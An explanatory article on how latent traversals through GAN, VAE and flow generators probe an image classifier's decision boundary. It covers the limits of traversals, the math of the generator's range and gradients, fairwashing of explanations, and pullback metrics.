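# What Latent Traversals of an Image Generator Can and Cannot Reveal About a Classifier's Decision Boundary

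## How a latent traversal probes an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into classes, such as healthy and diseased lungs. Its developers can measure how often it is right, but it is much harder to tell which features of an image its decisions depend on, because it computes them using a very large number of learned weights that mean little individually.

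In a latent traversal, an image generator produces a series of pictures that change gradually, say from a young face to an old one. The classifier scores each picture, and the researcher looks for the place in the series where the decision changes. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Joshi et al. and Samangouei et al. introduced techniques of this kind in 2018, with paths that start at an input image and cross the classifier's boundary.

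### Classifier scores and the decision boundary

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, for a total of 196,608. The network uses these numbers to compute a classifier score for each class. The raw score, called a logit, can be any real number. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, so the decision is the same on either scale.

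A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images at which its highest-scoring class changes. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between two classes as the set of images x whose two logits are equal, f₁(x) = f₂(x). If the classifier has only two classes, each has a probability of one half on this boundary. In a classifier with ten classes, the decision changes at a tie between two of them only if no other class scores higher.

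The decision boundary separates regions of images that the classifier labels differently. For images with 196,608 values, it is generally a surface of 196,607 dimensions, which nobody can draw or inspect as a whole. A traversal tests it along a single line.

### How a GAN and a VAE turn a code into an image

A generator g turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into a complete image g(z). The code is far smaller than the image. In the StyleGAN family of generators, which researchers often use for faces, the default is 512 numbers (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025, *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*).

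A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns this mapping by training two networks against each other, an idea that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator g turns a random code z into an image g(z). The discriminator D sees both generated images and real ones from the training set, and estimates the probability D(x) that an image x is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise the average of log D(x) on real images plus the average of log(1 − D(g(z))) on generated ones, and adjusting the generator to lower the same quantity. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the best possible generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, and the best discriminator then outputs one half for every image, but real networks have no such guarantee. The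 paper also includes a small traversal, without a classifier, in which an image of a 1 turns into a 5 as the code moves in a straight line.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns by compressing images into codes and restoring them. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), an encoder network takes an image and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The VAE draws a code from that distribution, and a decoder network turns it back into an image. Training increases the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, minus a penalty called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction, and the penalty grows as the encoder's distribution for an image departs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution over all codes. Training improves both networks together, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019)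 gives a fuller derivation. The penalty also discourages the encoder from scattering its codes, which matters because a traversal has to pass through codes that belong to no training image. Once training ends, the decoder serves as the generator.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) describes GANs and VAEs as the earlier tools for altering images to explain a classifier. It calls diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many steps, the present standard. GANs are still in use; for example, *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) edits medical images with StyleGAN2, though its search does not use the classifier.

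### One traversal, step by step

The researcher first needs a starting code. A code drawn at random produces an invented face or digit. To explain a decision about a real photograph, the researcher has to find a code whose image resembles that photograph. A VAE's encoder supplies such a code directly. An ordinary GAN has no encoder, so the researcher either trains one afterwards or searches for the code z whose image g(z) differs least from the photograph, a procedure that Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) survey in *GAN Inversion*. The match is imperfect. Goldwasser and Hooker show three celebrity faces that StyleGAN3 reconstructed with an altered profile, altered eyes or altered hair.

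The next step is to choose a direction n, a list of numbers as long as the code. Researchers commonly take it from labelled examples (for instance, the direction that separates smiling from unsmiling faces) or from the main axes of variation in the generator's codes, as in *GANSpace* (2020). Other common choices are the line between the codes of two images and the slope of the classifier's score.

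The researcher adds the direction n to the code z in equal steps of size α, giving the codes z, z + αn, z + 2αn and so on. The generator g turns each code into a picture, and the classifier f scores the picture, giving one value of f(g(z)) per step. Suppose the classifier labels the first six pictures "young" and the rest "old". This flip shows that the path crosses the decision boundary somewhere between the sixth and seventh codes. Smaller steps would locate the crossing more exactly.

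*Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Traversal* (2021) uses a GAN whose latent code has two parts, one of which encodes the signs of COVID-19. The experimenters varied that part and held the other constant, moving from a lung without the disease to the same lung with it. They printed the classifier's probability under each picture, so a reader can find where the classifier's prediction changes and compare the pictures on either side to see what changed in the lung.

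Some traversals change direction along the way. Goldwasser and Hooker recompute the direction after each step so that every step raises the target class's score, and they stop once the score reaches a set value. In one of their examples, the classifier had misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0. A VAE with a 64-dimensional latent code generated the intermediate digits, and the probability of "6" rose at each step as the stroke at the top left grew longer. This suggests that the classifier misclassified the original digit because that stroke was too short.

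### Why researchers use generated images

The image just past the point where the decision flips is a counterfactual image, an altered version of the original that receives a different decision and is used to explain the first one. Oueslati and colleagues require that the decision really changes, the image stays realistic, and the alteration is small. The more familiar heat map marks the pixels that influenced a decision but doesn't show how they would have to differ to change it. A counterfactual image of a tumour scan could help a doctor judge whether the diagnosis depended on the shape, size or texture of a region.

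Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, made an early and influential case for using a generator. Their classifier recognized handwritten digits with 99.10 percent accuracy on test images, and their GAN generated digits from a code of ten numbers. They started each time from the same 9 and adjusted the code until the classifier classified the image as another chosen digit, with a penalty on the difference in pixels from the original. The intermediate pictures are mostly legible digits, and they show which strokes had to move. On the way to a 2 or a 6, the 9 first turned into a 0. Liu and colleagues take paths like these as evidence both about how digit images are arranged and about which digits the classifier treats as similar. But the detour through 0 may come from the way the GAN lays out its codes as easily as from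 the classifier.

Liu and colleagues' second experiment used a classifier that labels celebrity faces "young" or "old", and a GAN-based editor that changes named attributes of a photograph, such as hair colour. The search therefore ran over attributes rather than a free latent code. They locked the editor's own young/old attribute and let the search change the other twelve. In all three examples they show of women's faces moving from "young" to "old", the women acquired eyeglasses. Glasses were much more common among people labelled "old" in the training data, so the classifier had probably picked up the association. The main attraction of the method is that it can reveal such associations without anyone having to suspect them beforehand.

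An alternative is to search the pixels directly, without a generator, for the smallest change that flips the decision. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a target class, they looked for the smallest array r such that the classifier assigns x + r to that class, while keeping all pixel values within the permitted range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a viewer could hardly see. In one set of photographs, the altered versions looked the same as the originals, but the network labelled them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They used the term adversarial examples for altered images that the classifier gets wrong although the true class has not changed. The problem persists, judging by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks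 Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

The same calculation can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual images. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes them by two properties. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly, as when a 9 is changed into a real 4 and the label changes with it. A counterfactual should also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be somewhat further away. The ostrich images pose a simpler practical problem for someone who wants an explanation, because the change is invisible and gives them nothing to interpret.

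A GAN reduces this problem by making a meaningful path more likely, but somebody still has to look at the pictures. Liu and colleagues claimed that a GAN "guarantees" that the search explores the set of all possible meaningful images. That is too strong, because a GAN can explore only the images it is able to make, and even among those, some changes in the classifier's decision have no visible meaning. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches through latent codes can still end in adversarial examples, some of them on realistic generated images, because a powerful generator is flexible enough to produce small changes that exploit the classifier. A ten-number code for digits probably leaves little room for this, while a StyleGAN code for faces leaves much more.

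### Three questions about one boundary

When a traversal of faces flips at the point where glasses appear, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier's boundary runs between faces with and without glasses. That sentence could answer any of three questions:

- Where does the decision change among the images that this generator can produce?
- Where does it change among natural photographs of the same subject?
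- Where does it change among all possible arrays of pixels, including those that no camera or generator would ever produce?

A traversal directly reveals the classifier's decision boundary only among generated images, because every score has the form f(g(z)), the classifier applied to the generator's output. The calculation uses no photographs after the encoding step.

Finding out how the classifier responds to real photographs requires testing it on real photographs. For glasses, these could be pictures of the same people with and without them. The imbalance that Liu and colleagues found in the training data makes it likely that real glasses would push the score in the same direction, but it does not measure how far, or how often the decision would change.

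Finding a classifier's boundary in pixel space, the space of all pixel arrays, does not require a generator. Paiton and colleagues searched for the nearest boundary crossings around small test photographs in 50 mutually perpendicular directions. For networks with ordinary training, they found the boundary so close in these directions that the changes needed to cross it were not noticeable. So if a traversal changes a face's label only after adding visible glasses, that does not show that the face was far from the boundary in pixel space.

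Even the first image in a traversal can differ from the photograph it represents. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020), which traces paths through a VAE's latent space, compares the classifier's probabilities for the original images with those for their reconstructions. If the two differ, the traversal starts from a prediction that the classifier never made about the photograph. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), which lets users edit generated images and see how the classifier responds, includes coverage of the whole space of relevant input images among its criteria for a generator. Unless a generator comes close to this, researchers need further tests before they can apply results from generated images to photographs.

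## Which part of the decision boundary a generator can reach

Every score in a latent traversal is a value of the function h(z) = f(g(z)), where z is the latent code, g is the generator and f is the classifier. This function, the restricted classifier, applies f only to images in the generator's range, which is the set of images g can output from the latent codes in use.

For a decision between two classes, let f be the difference between their logits, so that f is zero on the decision boundary. The restricted classifier's boundary is the set of codes for which h(z) = 0. Each of these codes produces an image that lies both on f's boundary and in the generator's range. A traversal can locate only the points on f's boundary that are in this range.

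### The size of the range

Zaher and colleagues give conditions under which the generator's range is a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the latent code has numbers. The generator must be smooth, and a small change to the code in any direction must change the image. A code of 512 numbers then gives a 512-dimensional surface in the space of 256 by 256 colour images, which has 196,608 dimensions. At any image in the range, 512 independent directions run along the surface and the other 196,096 are perpendicular to it. The part of the decision boundary that lies in the range generally has 511 dimensions, while the whole boundary has 196,607.

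The images a generator can produce are roughly like a curved sheet of paper in a room, and the classifier's decision boundary is like a wall dividing the room. The wall cuts the sheet along a line. Measurements taken only on the paper can trace that line exactly, but they can't show which way the wall leans above and below the sheet.

Researchers usually assume that natural images of one subject also lie near a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold. Many papers, including that of Zaher and colleagues, use the same name for the generator's range, but the two sets are different. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that a trained generator only approximates the true surface. An image can therefore be on the data manifold but outside the range, or the reverse.

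### What the generator does to the classifier's gradient

Many traversals follow the slope of the classifier's score, and the generator changes that slope. The gradient of f at an image, written ∇f, is a list with one number per pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the score rises as that pixel value increases, and together they point in the direction of steepest rise. The gradient of h is a much shorter list, with one number per entry in the latent code.

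The generator's Jacobian J connects the two gradients. It is a matrix with one row per pixel value and one column per latent number, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel value changes as that latent number increases. Each column therefore describes how the whole image changes when one latent number increases slightly, and together the columns span all the directions along the generator's range.

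Suppose that one latent number increases by a small amount ε. The image changes by ε times the matching column of J. To find the change in the score, multiply each entry of that column by the matching entry of ∇f, add up the products, and multiply the sum by ε. Repeating this for every latent number gives the chain rule:

∇h(z) = Jᵀ ∇f(g(z)),

where Jᵀ, the transpose, is J with its rows and columns exchanged.

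Any gradient ∇f splits into a part t that runs along the range and a part n perpendicular to it. Two lists of numbers are perpendicular when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Since n is perpendicular to every column of J, Jᵀn = 0, and so

∇h(z) = Jᵀ(t + n) = Jᵀt.

The part of the classifier's gradient perpendicular to the generator's range drops out of the gradient of h exactly, however large it is. Training the generator better does not change this unless it changes the range itself. If a classifier's score depends mainly on changes perpendicular to the range, h can be almost flat at a point where f is very steep.

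### An example with three pixels

Imagine images with only three pixel values, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the classifier

f(x) = x₁ + 10x₃ − 1,

which chooses class A when f is negative and class B when it is positive. The generator has a code of two numbers and always sets the third pixel to zero: g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, 0). Its range is a flat plane.

The restricted classifier is h(z) = z₁ − 1. A traversal from the origin, where all three pixels are zero, starts with a score of −1. The score rises with z₁, and the decision flips at z₁ = 1. The researcher would conclude that the first pixel has to increase by 1 to change the decision and that nothing else affects it.

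The gradient of f is (1, 0, 10). Its length is √101, about 10.05, so the nearest boundary point is 1/√101, or about 0.0995, from the origin. That point is (0.0099, 0, 0.0990), which differs from the origin almost entirely in the third pixel. The boundary is about ten times closer than the traversal suggests, in a direction the generator cannot move the image.

The following table lists other classifiers that give exactly the same traversal. The last column gives their scores for an image the generator cannot produce.

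| Classifier f(x) | Restricted classifier h(z) | Distance from the origin to the nearest boundary | Score of the image (0, 0, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 10x₃ − 1 | z₁ − 1 | 0.0995 | 1 |
| x₁ − 1 | z₁ − 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ − 1000x₃ − 1 | z₁ − 1 | 0.001 | −201 |

The second classifier ignores the third pixel, and the traversal gives a correct description of that classifier. The third classifier depends on that pixel a hundred times more strongly than the first, and in the opposite direction. One image with x₃ = 0.2 is enough to tell all three apart.

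A traversal gives an upper bound on the pixel distance from a generated image to the nearest decision boundary. Every boundary point in the generator's range is also a boundary point in pixel space, so the nearest boundary may be closer than the flip the traversal finds, but it cannot be farther away. A flip after a tiny pixel change therefore shows that the decision is fragile at that image.

### Classifiers that no traversal can tell apart

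The same reasoning works for any generator g and any pair of classifiers f₁ and f₂. If f₁ and f₂ give the same score to every image in the range of g, then f₁(g(z)) = f₂(g(z)) for every code z, so their restricted classifiers are the same function.

The two lists of scores match however the researcher chooses the path. On a fixed path, they match at every step. If the researcher uses the scores to choose each step, both runs start from the same code, produce the same score and gradient there, and so move to the same second code, and likewise at every later step. A longer path, finer steps or a million starting points would still produce two identical sets of pictures and scores.

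No traversal can distinguish two classifiers that agree on every image in the generator's range. If they differ on even one image in the range, some traversal can find the difference, although a particular one may miss it. This limit does not invalidate positive findings. When a generated face flips from "young" to "old", the classifier does assign those two images to different classes.

Training does not ensure that two networks which agree on all ordinary images will behave similarly elsewhere, so the problem shown by the artificial three-pixel classifiers may also arise in trained networks. Training adjusts a network's scores on the training images, which lie near the data manifold, and puts little direct constraint on how the scores change in directions perpendicular to it.

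### Changing a classifier away from the data manifold

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that a smooth function on a surface can be extended to the surrounding space with any chosen slopes perpendicular to the surface, provided those slopes vary smoothly. So for a given classifier, there is a second one with the same scores on the data manifold and almost any chosen gradient.

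If the manifold has d dimensions and the image space has D, the second classifier's gradient can match a chosen target with a mean squared error of at most d/D, after suitable rescaling. For a 512-dimensional surface in a space of 196,608 pixel values, d/D is about 0.0026. The theorem is about the data manifold, but its proof uses only the geometry of the surface, so it also applies to a generator's range that is smooth and closed and does not cross itself.

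"Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent" gives a simple example of a bank that decides on loans. The original classifier gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so it discriminates heavily against women, and its gradient shows this. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. If everyone pays exactly 40 percent of their income in tax, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and an explanation based on them makes the decision look almost entirely financial.

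Anders and colleagues then did the same with image classifiers. They used handwritten digits (the MNIST data set), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). For each trained network, they trained a second one with two aims: to reproduce the first network's outputs, and to produce explanation maps in the shape of the number 42. They altered four kinds of explanation:

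- Gradient maps, which show how the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel.
- Gradient-times-input maps, which multiply each of those responses by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference image to the image in question and scales it by the difference between the two.
- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which distributes the final score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share.

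The new maps closely resembled the 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Both results held on test images the second network had not been trained on. A single manipulated network altered all three gradient-based explanations.

These experiments changed heat maps rather than latent traversals, but they matter for traversals because the manipulated network's outputs stayed nearly the same as the original's. If a generator's images are close enough to the data that the two networks also agree on them, traversals of the original and manipulated networks will look almost identical. A careful comparison of scores might still find small differences, since the agreement in the experiments was approximate.

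As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the data manifold, which removes the component perpendicular to the manifold. If the projection is exact, any two classifiers that agree on the manifold have identical gradient explanations. In practice, the projection uses an estimate of the manifold. For digits and clothing, they fitted a flat surface through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. For CIFAR10, they used the Jacobian of an autoencoder, a simpler relative of the VAE, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected explanations were much harder to manipulate, even when they trained a network specifically to manipulate them.

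A latent traversal has this protection built in, because Jᵀ also removes the perpendicular part of the gradient. Whether this is an advantage depends on what the perpendicular part represents. Anders and colleagues regard it as essentially random, since training does not determine it, and they found that removing it gave cleaner maps. This argument is good if the estimated surface includes every case that occurs in reality. In the loan example, the surface includes only applicants who pay exactly 40 percent in tax. A real applicant with a tax allowance would fall slightly off it. If their taxes differed from the expected amount by 0.01 in the bank's rescaled units, the manipulated classifier's raw score would shift by 10, enough to decide almost any application, so the removed part of the gradient would describe a real effect on that applicant's outcome.

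### Natural changes outside the range

The same problem arises with photographs. Whether a change to an image stays in the range is one question, and whether it could occur in a photograph is another. Taken together, they divide changes into three kinds:

- Natural changes that the generator can draw, such as a smile on a generated face. A traversal can measure the classifier's response to them.
- Natural changes that the generator cannot draw. A camera could record them, but no latent code produces them.
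- Changes that are not natural, such as a faint pattern across all the pixels that no camera would record. Adversarial examples often rely on changes like this.

Limiting a search to the generator's range rules out many unnatural changes, but also the natural changes that the generator cannot produce. The formula ∇h = Jᵀ∇f removes any component of ∇f perpendicular to the range, whether or not it corresponds to a natural change. In the three-pixel example, x₃ could represent meaningless sensor noise or a mark that appears in half of all real photographs, and the calculation would be the same. Telling the two apart requires information about real photographs, which neither h nor its gradient provides.

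Images outside the generator's range can still matter. A classifier may rely on a feature that is common in its training photographs but that the generator leaves out. This reliance affects the classifier's decisions in ordinary use, yet every traversal would look the same if the classifier ignored the feature.

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) prove that small latent steps with a GAN or an autoencoder stay on the data manifold, provided that the generator's range contains the whole manifold. Under that condition, the generator can draw every natural change. Their experiments suggest that real generators do not fully meet it, since a GAN trained on celebrity faces failed to reproduce an arm properly in one photograph. They also point out that an autoencoder loses information unless its training is perfect and its code has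 exactly as many dimensions as the data.

The generator can also produce images that no camera would record, such as a face with a smeared ear. If the classifier's predicted label changes between two such images, its decision boundary does lie between them, but that part of the boundary may be irrelevant to photographs.

### Generators with an unrestricted range

Some generators, such as normalizing flows, do not have a narrow range. A normalizing flow is a network made entirely of reversible layers, and its latent code has one number for every pixel value. Each image has exactly one code, and running the network backwards recovers that code without loss.

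The Jacobian of a flow is square and invertible, so Jᵀn is zero only if n is zero, and no part of the classifier's gradient disappears completely. Every image has a code, so if two classifiers disagree about an image, their restricted classifiers disagree at its code. The argument that some classifiers are indistinguishable therefore does not apply to flows. However, every layer of a flow has to be as large as the image, and the memory this requires makes flows hard to use at high resolution.

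With no confined range, one might expect a search through a flow's codes to produce the same invisible changes as a search through pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues explain why it usually does not. Suppose the researcher moves the code a small distance λ∇h, where λ is the step size. The Jacobian converts this into a change in the image of approximately

λ J Jᵀ ∇f.

A search in pixel space would move the image by λ∇f, without the factor JJᵀ. The singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J shows what this factor does. It gives a set of perpendicular directions in the image, each with a singular value σ, which is how far the image moves when the code moves one unit in the corresponding latent direction. JJᵀ multiplies the gradient's component in each direction by σ². One σ comes from converting the image gradient into a latent gradient, and the other from converting the latent step back into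 an image change. For a direction with a singular value of 0.01, only one ten-thousandth of the original component remains.

In a well-trained flow, the directions that lead off the data manifold have small singular values. The codes form a cloud that is equally wide in every direction, whereas natural images form a thin layer around the manifold, so the flow has to compress the cloud strongly in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that if the flow's distribution is close enough to that of the data, the factor σ² in these directions approaches zero as the layer becomes thinner.

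The three-pixel example shows the effect if we replace its generator with the invertible one g(z₁, z₂, z₃) = (z₁, z₂, 0.01z₃), which compresses the third pixel instead of fixing it at zero. For the classifier f(x) = x₁ + 10x₃ − 1, the restricted classifier becomes h(z) = z₁ + 0.1z₃ − 1. A traversal that follows its gradient from the origin changes the image in the direction (1, 0, 0.001) and finds the boundary at a distance of about 0.990, which is almost the same misleading answer as before.

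However, the gradient of h now has an entry of 0.1 for z₃, where the classifier x₁ − 1 would have zero, so the dependence on the third pixel is detectable in the scores. A researcher who changed only z₃ would also see the classification flip at z₃ = 10, where the third pixel is only 0.1. But if the codes follow the usual standard normal distribution, 10 is ten standard deviations from the mean, and random sampling would practically never reach it. An invertible generator can reach the whole boundary in principle, but the usual ways of choosing a path still miss most of it.

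Dombrowski and colleagues tested their theory on points along a helix, a one-dimensional curve in three-dimensional space. They trained a classifier to separate the upper half from the lower half, then ran 1,000 successful searches in the original space and 1,000 through the flow's codes. The searches in the original space ended at a median distance of 2.34 from the helix, and those through the codes ended at a median distance of 0.01. For flows trained on images, they measured the singular values at 100 random images per data set and found a few large values and many small ones, as the theory predicts.

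The resulting pictures were also easy to interpret. Turning a 4 into a 9 closed the gap at the top of the digit, and turning a face from "not blond" to "blond" mostly changed the hair. Separately trained, simpler classifiers assigned the new labels to these images much more often than to images found by searching through pixels. This is good evidence that the changes were meaningful, but it doesn't show that the original classifier would respond only to these changes, because the suppressed directions were still there.

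*Diffeomorphic Optimization* (Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to diffusion models and to flow-matching models, which turn random noise into data by following a learned velocity field. It proves that a gradient step in the latent space is equivalent to a gradient step along the data manifold, apart from a correction proportional to the square of the step size. Like the earlier work, it links this equivalence to small singular values in the directions that lead away from the data. Its experiments involved designing and modifying proteins, so they do not test how well the result holds for image classifiers.

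The theorem assumes that the generator maps its latent space one-to-one onto the data manifold, which for a trained model means the manifold as the model has learned it. If the training images contained few examples of some feature, the model may compress the directions that would produce it as strongly as it compresses noise. Small singular values would then suppress a natural change along with the unnatural ones. So flows and diffusion models soften the restriction, but it is still necessary to check which natural changes the model has learned.

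Latent steps do not always stay near the data. Pegios and colleagues built a curved surface in three dimensions with a hole in the middle and trained a normalizing flow on points from it. The flow represented the hole poorly, and its latent paths ran straight through it. Small singular values keep a path close to the surface, but they don't prevent it from crossing a gap within the surface. Pegios and colleagues then used a VAE that also estimates its own uncertainty, and penalized movement where that uncertainty was high. The resulting paths went around the hole, although crossing it remained possible. If a path between two photographs crosses a gap like this, the classifier's decision may flip at an image that resembles neither photograph and that no camera would record.

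## What the classifier's scores along a traversal show about the boundary

The shape of the curve formed by a classifier's scores along a traversal depends on how fast the generator changes the picture as well as on how the classifier responds. A steep rise therefore does not always mean that the decision boundary is sharp, nor does a long flat stretch always mean that the classifier is certain.

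As before, the score for a decision between two classes is the difference between their logits, which is zero on the boundary.

### Crossings, plateaus and jumps

Suppose the score is −0.8 at the fourth code and 0.5 at the fifth. Generators and classifiers are normally continuous functions, so a small enough change in the code changes the score only slightly. The score must therefore be zero somewhere between the two codes, which means the traversal crosses the decision boundary between these two images. Opposite signs at neighbouring codes imply an odd number of crossings, usually one but possibly three or five, while equal signs imply an even number, such as zero or two. Smaller steps make a traversal less likely to miss a pair of crossings, but they can't rule it out.

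A crossing does not give the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the path is perpendicular to it, the distance to the crossing equals the margin. If the path is 80 degrees from perpendicular, that distance is almost six times the margin, and the scores alone do not reveal the angle. A crossing also does not show how the boundary curves, since it locates only one point on a surface with many thousands of dimensions.

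Some paths cross the boundary several times. A classifier might label a series of animal faces "cat", then "dog", then "cat" and then "dog" again. The path must have left the "cat" region and returned to it, but the two "cat" stretches may belong to a single region that bends around the path. The generator can also cause repeated crossings. If a smile widens, narrows and widens again along a path, the path can cross a flat boundary three times. Looking at the pictures usually shows which explanation is right.

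Plateaus are harder to interpret, and the scale matters. A logit difference of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993, and a difference of 10 to 0.99995, so a curve of probabilities looks flat even while the logit doubles. If the logit itself stays flat, there are three possible reasons:

- The generator is hardly changing the picture.
- The picture is changing, but the classifier does not respond to the change.
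- The classifier responds to two changes that cancel out, such as wrinkles that raise the score for "old" and darkening hair that lowers it.

Comparing neighbouring pictures pixel by pixel is enough to detect the first case. Telling the other two apart requires additional paths on which the wrinkles and the hair change by different amounts.

A steep jump in the score is similarly ambiguous. Either the classifier is very sensitive to what changed, or the generator changed the image a lot in one step.

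### What a grid of latent codes adds

A traversal can follow two directions at once. The researcher picks directions n₁ and n₂ and scores the pictures g(z + an₁ + bn₂) for, say, 21 values of a and 21 values of b, which gives a grid of 441 scores. The line on this grid where the score is zero is a section of the boundary, while a traversal along one direction finds only a point on it. If n₁ adds a smile and n₂ adds age, the grid shows whether an older face needs a wider smile to flip the decision, which separate traversals for smiling and age could not show.

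The map is still only a slice, so two "dog" areas that look separate on it may join in a direction that the grid does not include, just as a cut through the middle of a ring doughnut leaves two separate discs. It is safer to infer that areas are connected than that they are separate. If a chain of neighbouring grid points labelled "dog" links two pictures, the "dog" region very probably connects them, unless a thin strip of another class runs between the points. A bend in the zero line is also ambiguous, because a generator that changes the picture unevenly can make a flat boundary look curved.

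### How the generator's step size bends the curve

Imagine a latent code with a single number z that controls one visible quantity q, such as the width of a smile. The generator makes q = z³, and the classifier's logit is 4q − 2. This classifier is as simple as possible, because every equal increase in q raises the logit by the same amount. A traversal with equal steps in z gives these scores:

| Latent code z | Visible quantity q | Logit | Probability |
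|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | −1.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.422 | −0.31 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

The last step accounts for more than half of the total rise in the logit. The generator barely changes the smile near z = 0 and changes it quickly near z = 1. Someone who saw only the codes and the probabilities would probably conclude instead that the classifier ignores slight smiles and has a sharp threshold above z = 0.75.

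If the researcher instead chooses codes that widen the smile by equal amounts (z = 0, 0.63, 0.79, 0.91 and 1), the logits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The probabilities are 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, without the sudden jump.

The same effect occurs with any generator. When the code moves in a direction n, the score changes at the rate

‖Jn‖ × s,

where J is the generator's Jacobian. The first factor, ‖Jn‖, is the pixel distance the picture moves per unit of latent code. The second, s, is the change in the score per unit of pixel distance in that direction, so only s describes the classifier. In the example, the slope of the logit is 12z², which is the generator's speed of 3z² multiplied by the classifier's constant sensitivity of 4. Dividing the change in score between two neighbouring pictures by the pixel distance between them gives an estimate of s, and it needs no pictures beyond those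 in the traversal.

### The pullback metric

The pullback metric builds this correction into the latent space. A small latent step dz moves the image by J dz, so the squared distance in pixel space is

dzᵀ JᵀJ dz.

The matrix G = JᵀJ converts latent steps into image distances and varies with the latent code. In the smile example, G is 9z⁴, so the image distance from 0 to z is the integral of √G dz, which is z³, or q. The logit is a straight line again when plotted against this distance.

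Pegios and colleagues use the metric to choose the path as well as to measure it. An ordinary search moves the code along the gradient of the classifier's loss. Their search multiplies that gradient by the inverse of G and fixes the length of the result, so the code moves in the direction that improves the score most for a given change in the data. They note that the path then no longer depends on how the generator arranges its codes. Replacing z by z³ in the example would change an ordinary traversal but not this one.

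One experiment tested the method on tables of personal data instead of images. It used a VAE with five latent numbers and 7,859 census records for which a classifier had correctly predicted an income below $50,000. After 100 steps, the ordinary search had flipped 99 percent of the decisions and the corrected search 96 percent. The ordinary search ended at an average distance of 0.33 from the nearest training record, compared with 0.06 for the corrected one. The corrected search stayed closer to the data but took longer to reach the boundary, having flipped only 70 percent of the decisions after 50 steps.

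Instead of plain pixel distance, we can use a matrix M that gives some image changes more weight than others, and the latent metric becomes JᵀMJ. Pegios and colleagues also tried measuring distance in the classifier's last hidden layer, the internal values h from which it computes its final score. They expected distances to be small where the class stays the same and to grow near the boundary. In one of their synthetic examples, this metric and the one based on plain data distance led to very different paths from the same starting point, and the path based on data distance ran more smoothly through the data.

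Measuring distance in the hidden layer limits how steep the score curve can be. The classifier's logit is a weighted sum w·h of the hidden values, so if one unit of distance is one unit of change in h, the logit can change by at most the length of w per unit anywhere on the path. A boundary that is very sharp in pixel distance would look gradual on this scale, because where the classifier is sensitive, a small pixel change produces a large change in h and counts as a long distance. Pixel distance measures how much an image changes numerically, while judging how much a person would notice requires a measure of visible difference. No single scale is the correct one, so a claim that a boundary is sharp means little without a stated scale.

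### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues applied these ideas to photographs, using StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. Their method is called Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, where a geodesic is the shortest path under a given metric. It measures visible difference with a robust network, an image classifier trained on deliberately altered images so that its internal features respond less to imperceptible changes.

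They first compared four ways to join the same pair of images:

- A straight line between the two latent codes passed through animals of no clear species, with warped shapes and deformed textures.
- The shortest path in pixel distance blended unrelated features of the two images halfway along.
- The shortest path in the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, looked better, but the pictures faded and the lighting shifted.
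- The shortest path in the features of a robust ResNet-50 changed smoothly from one image to the other.

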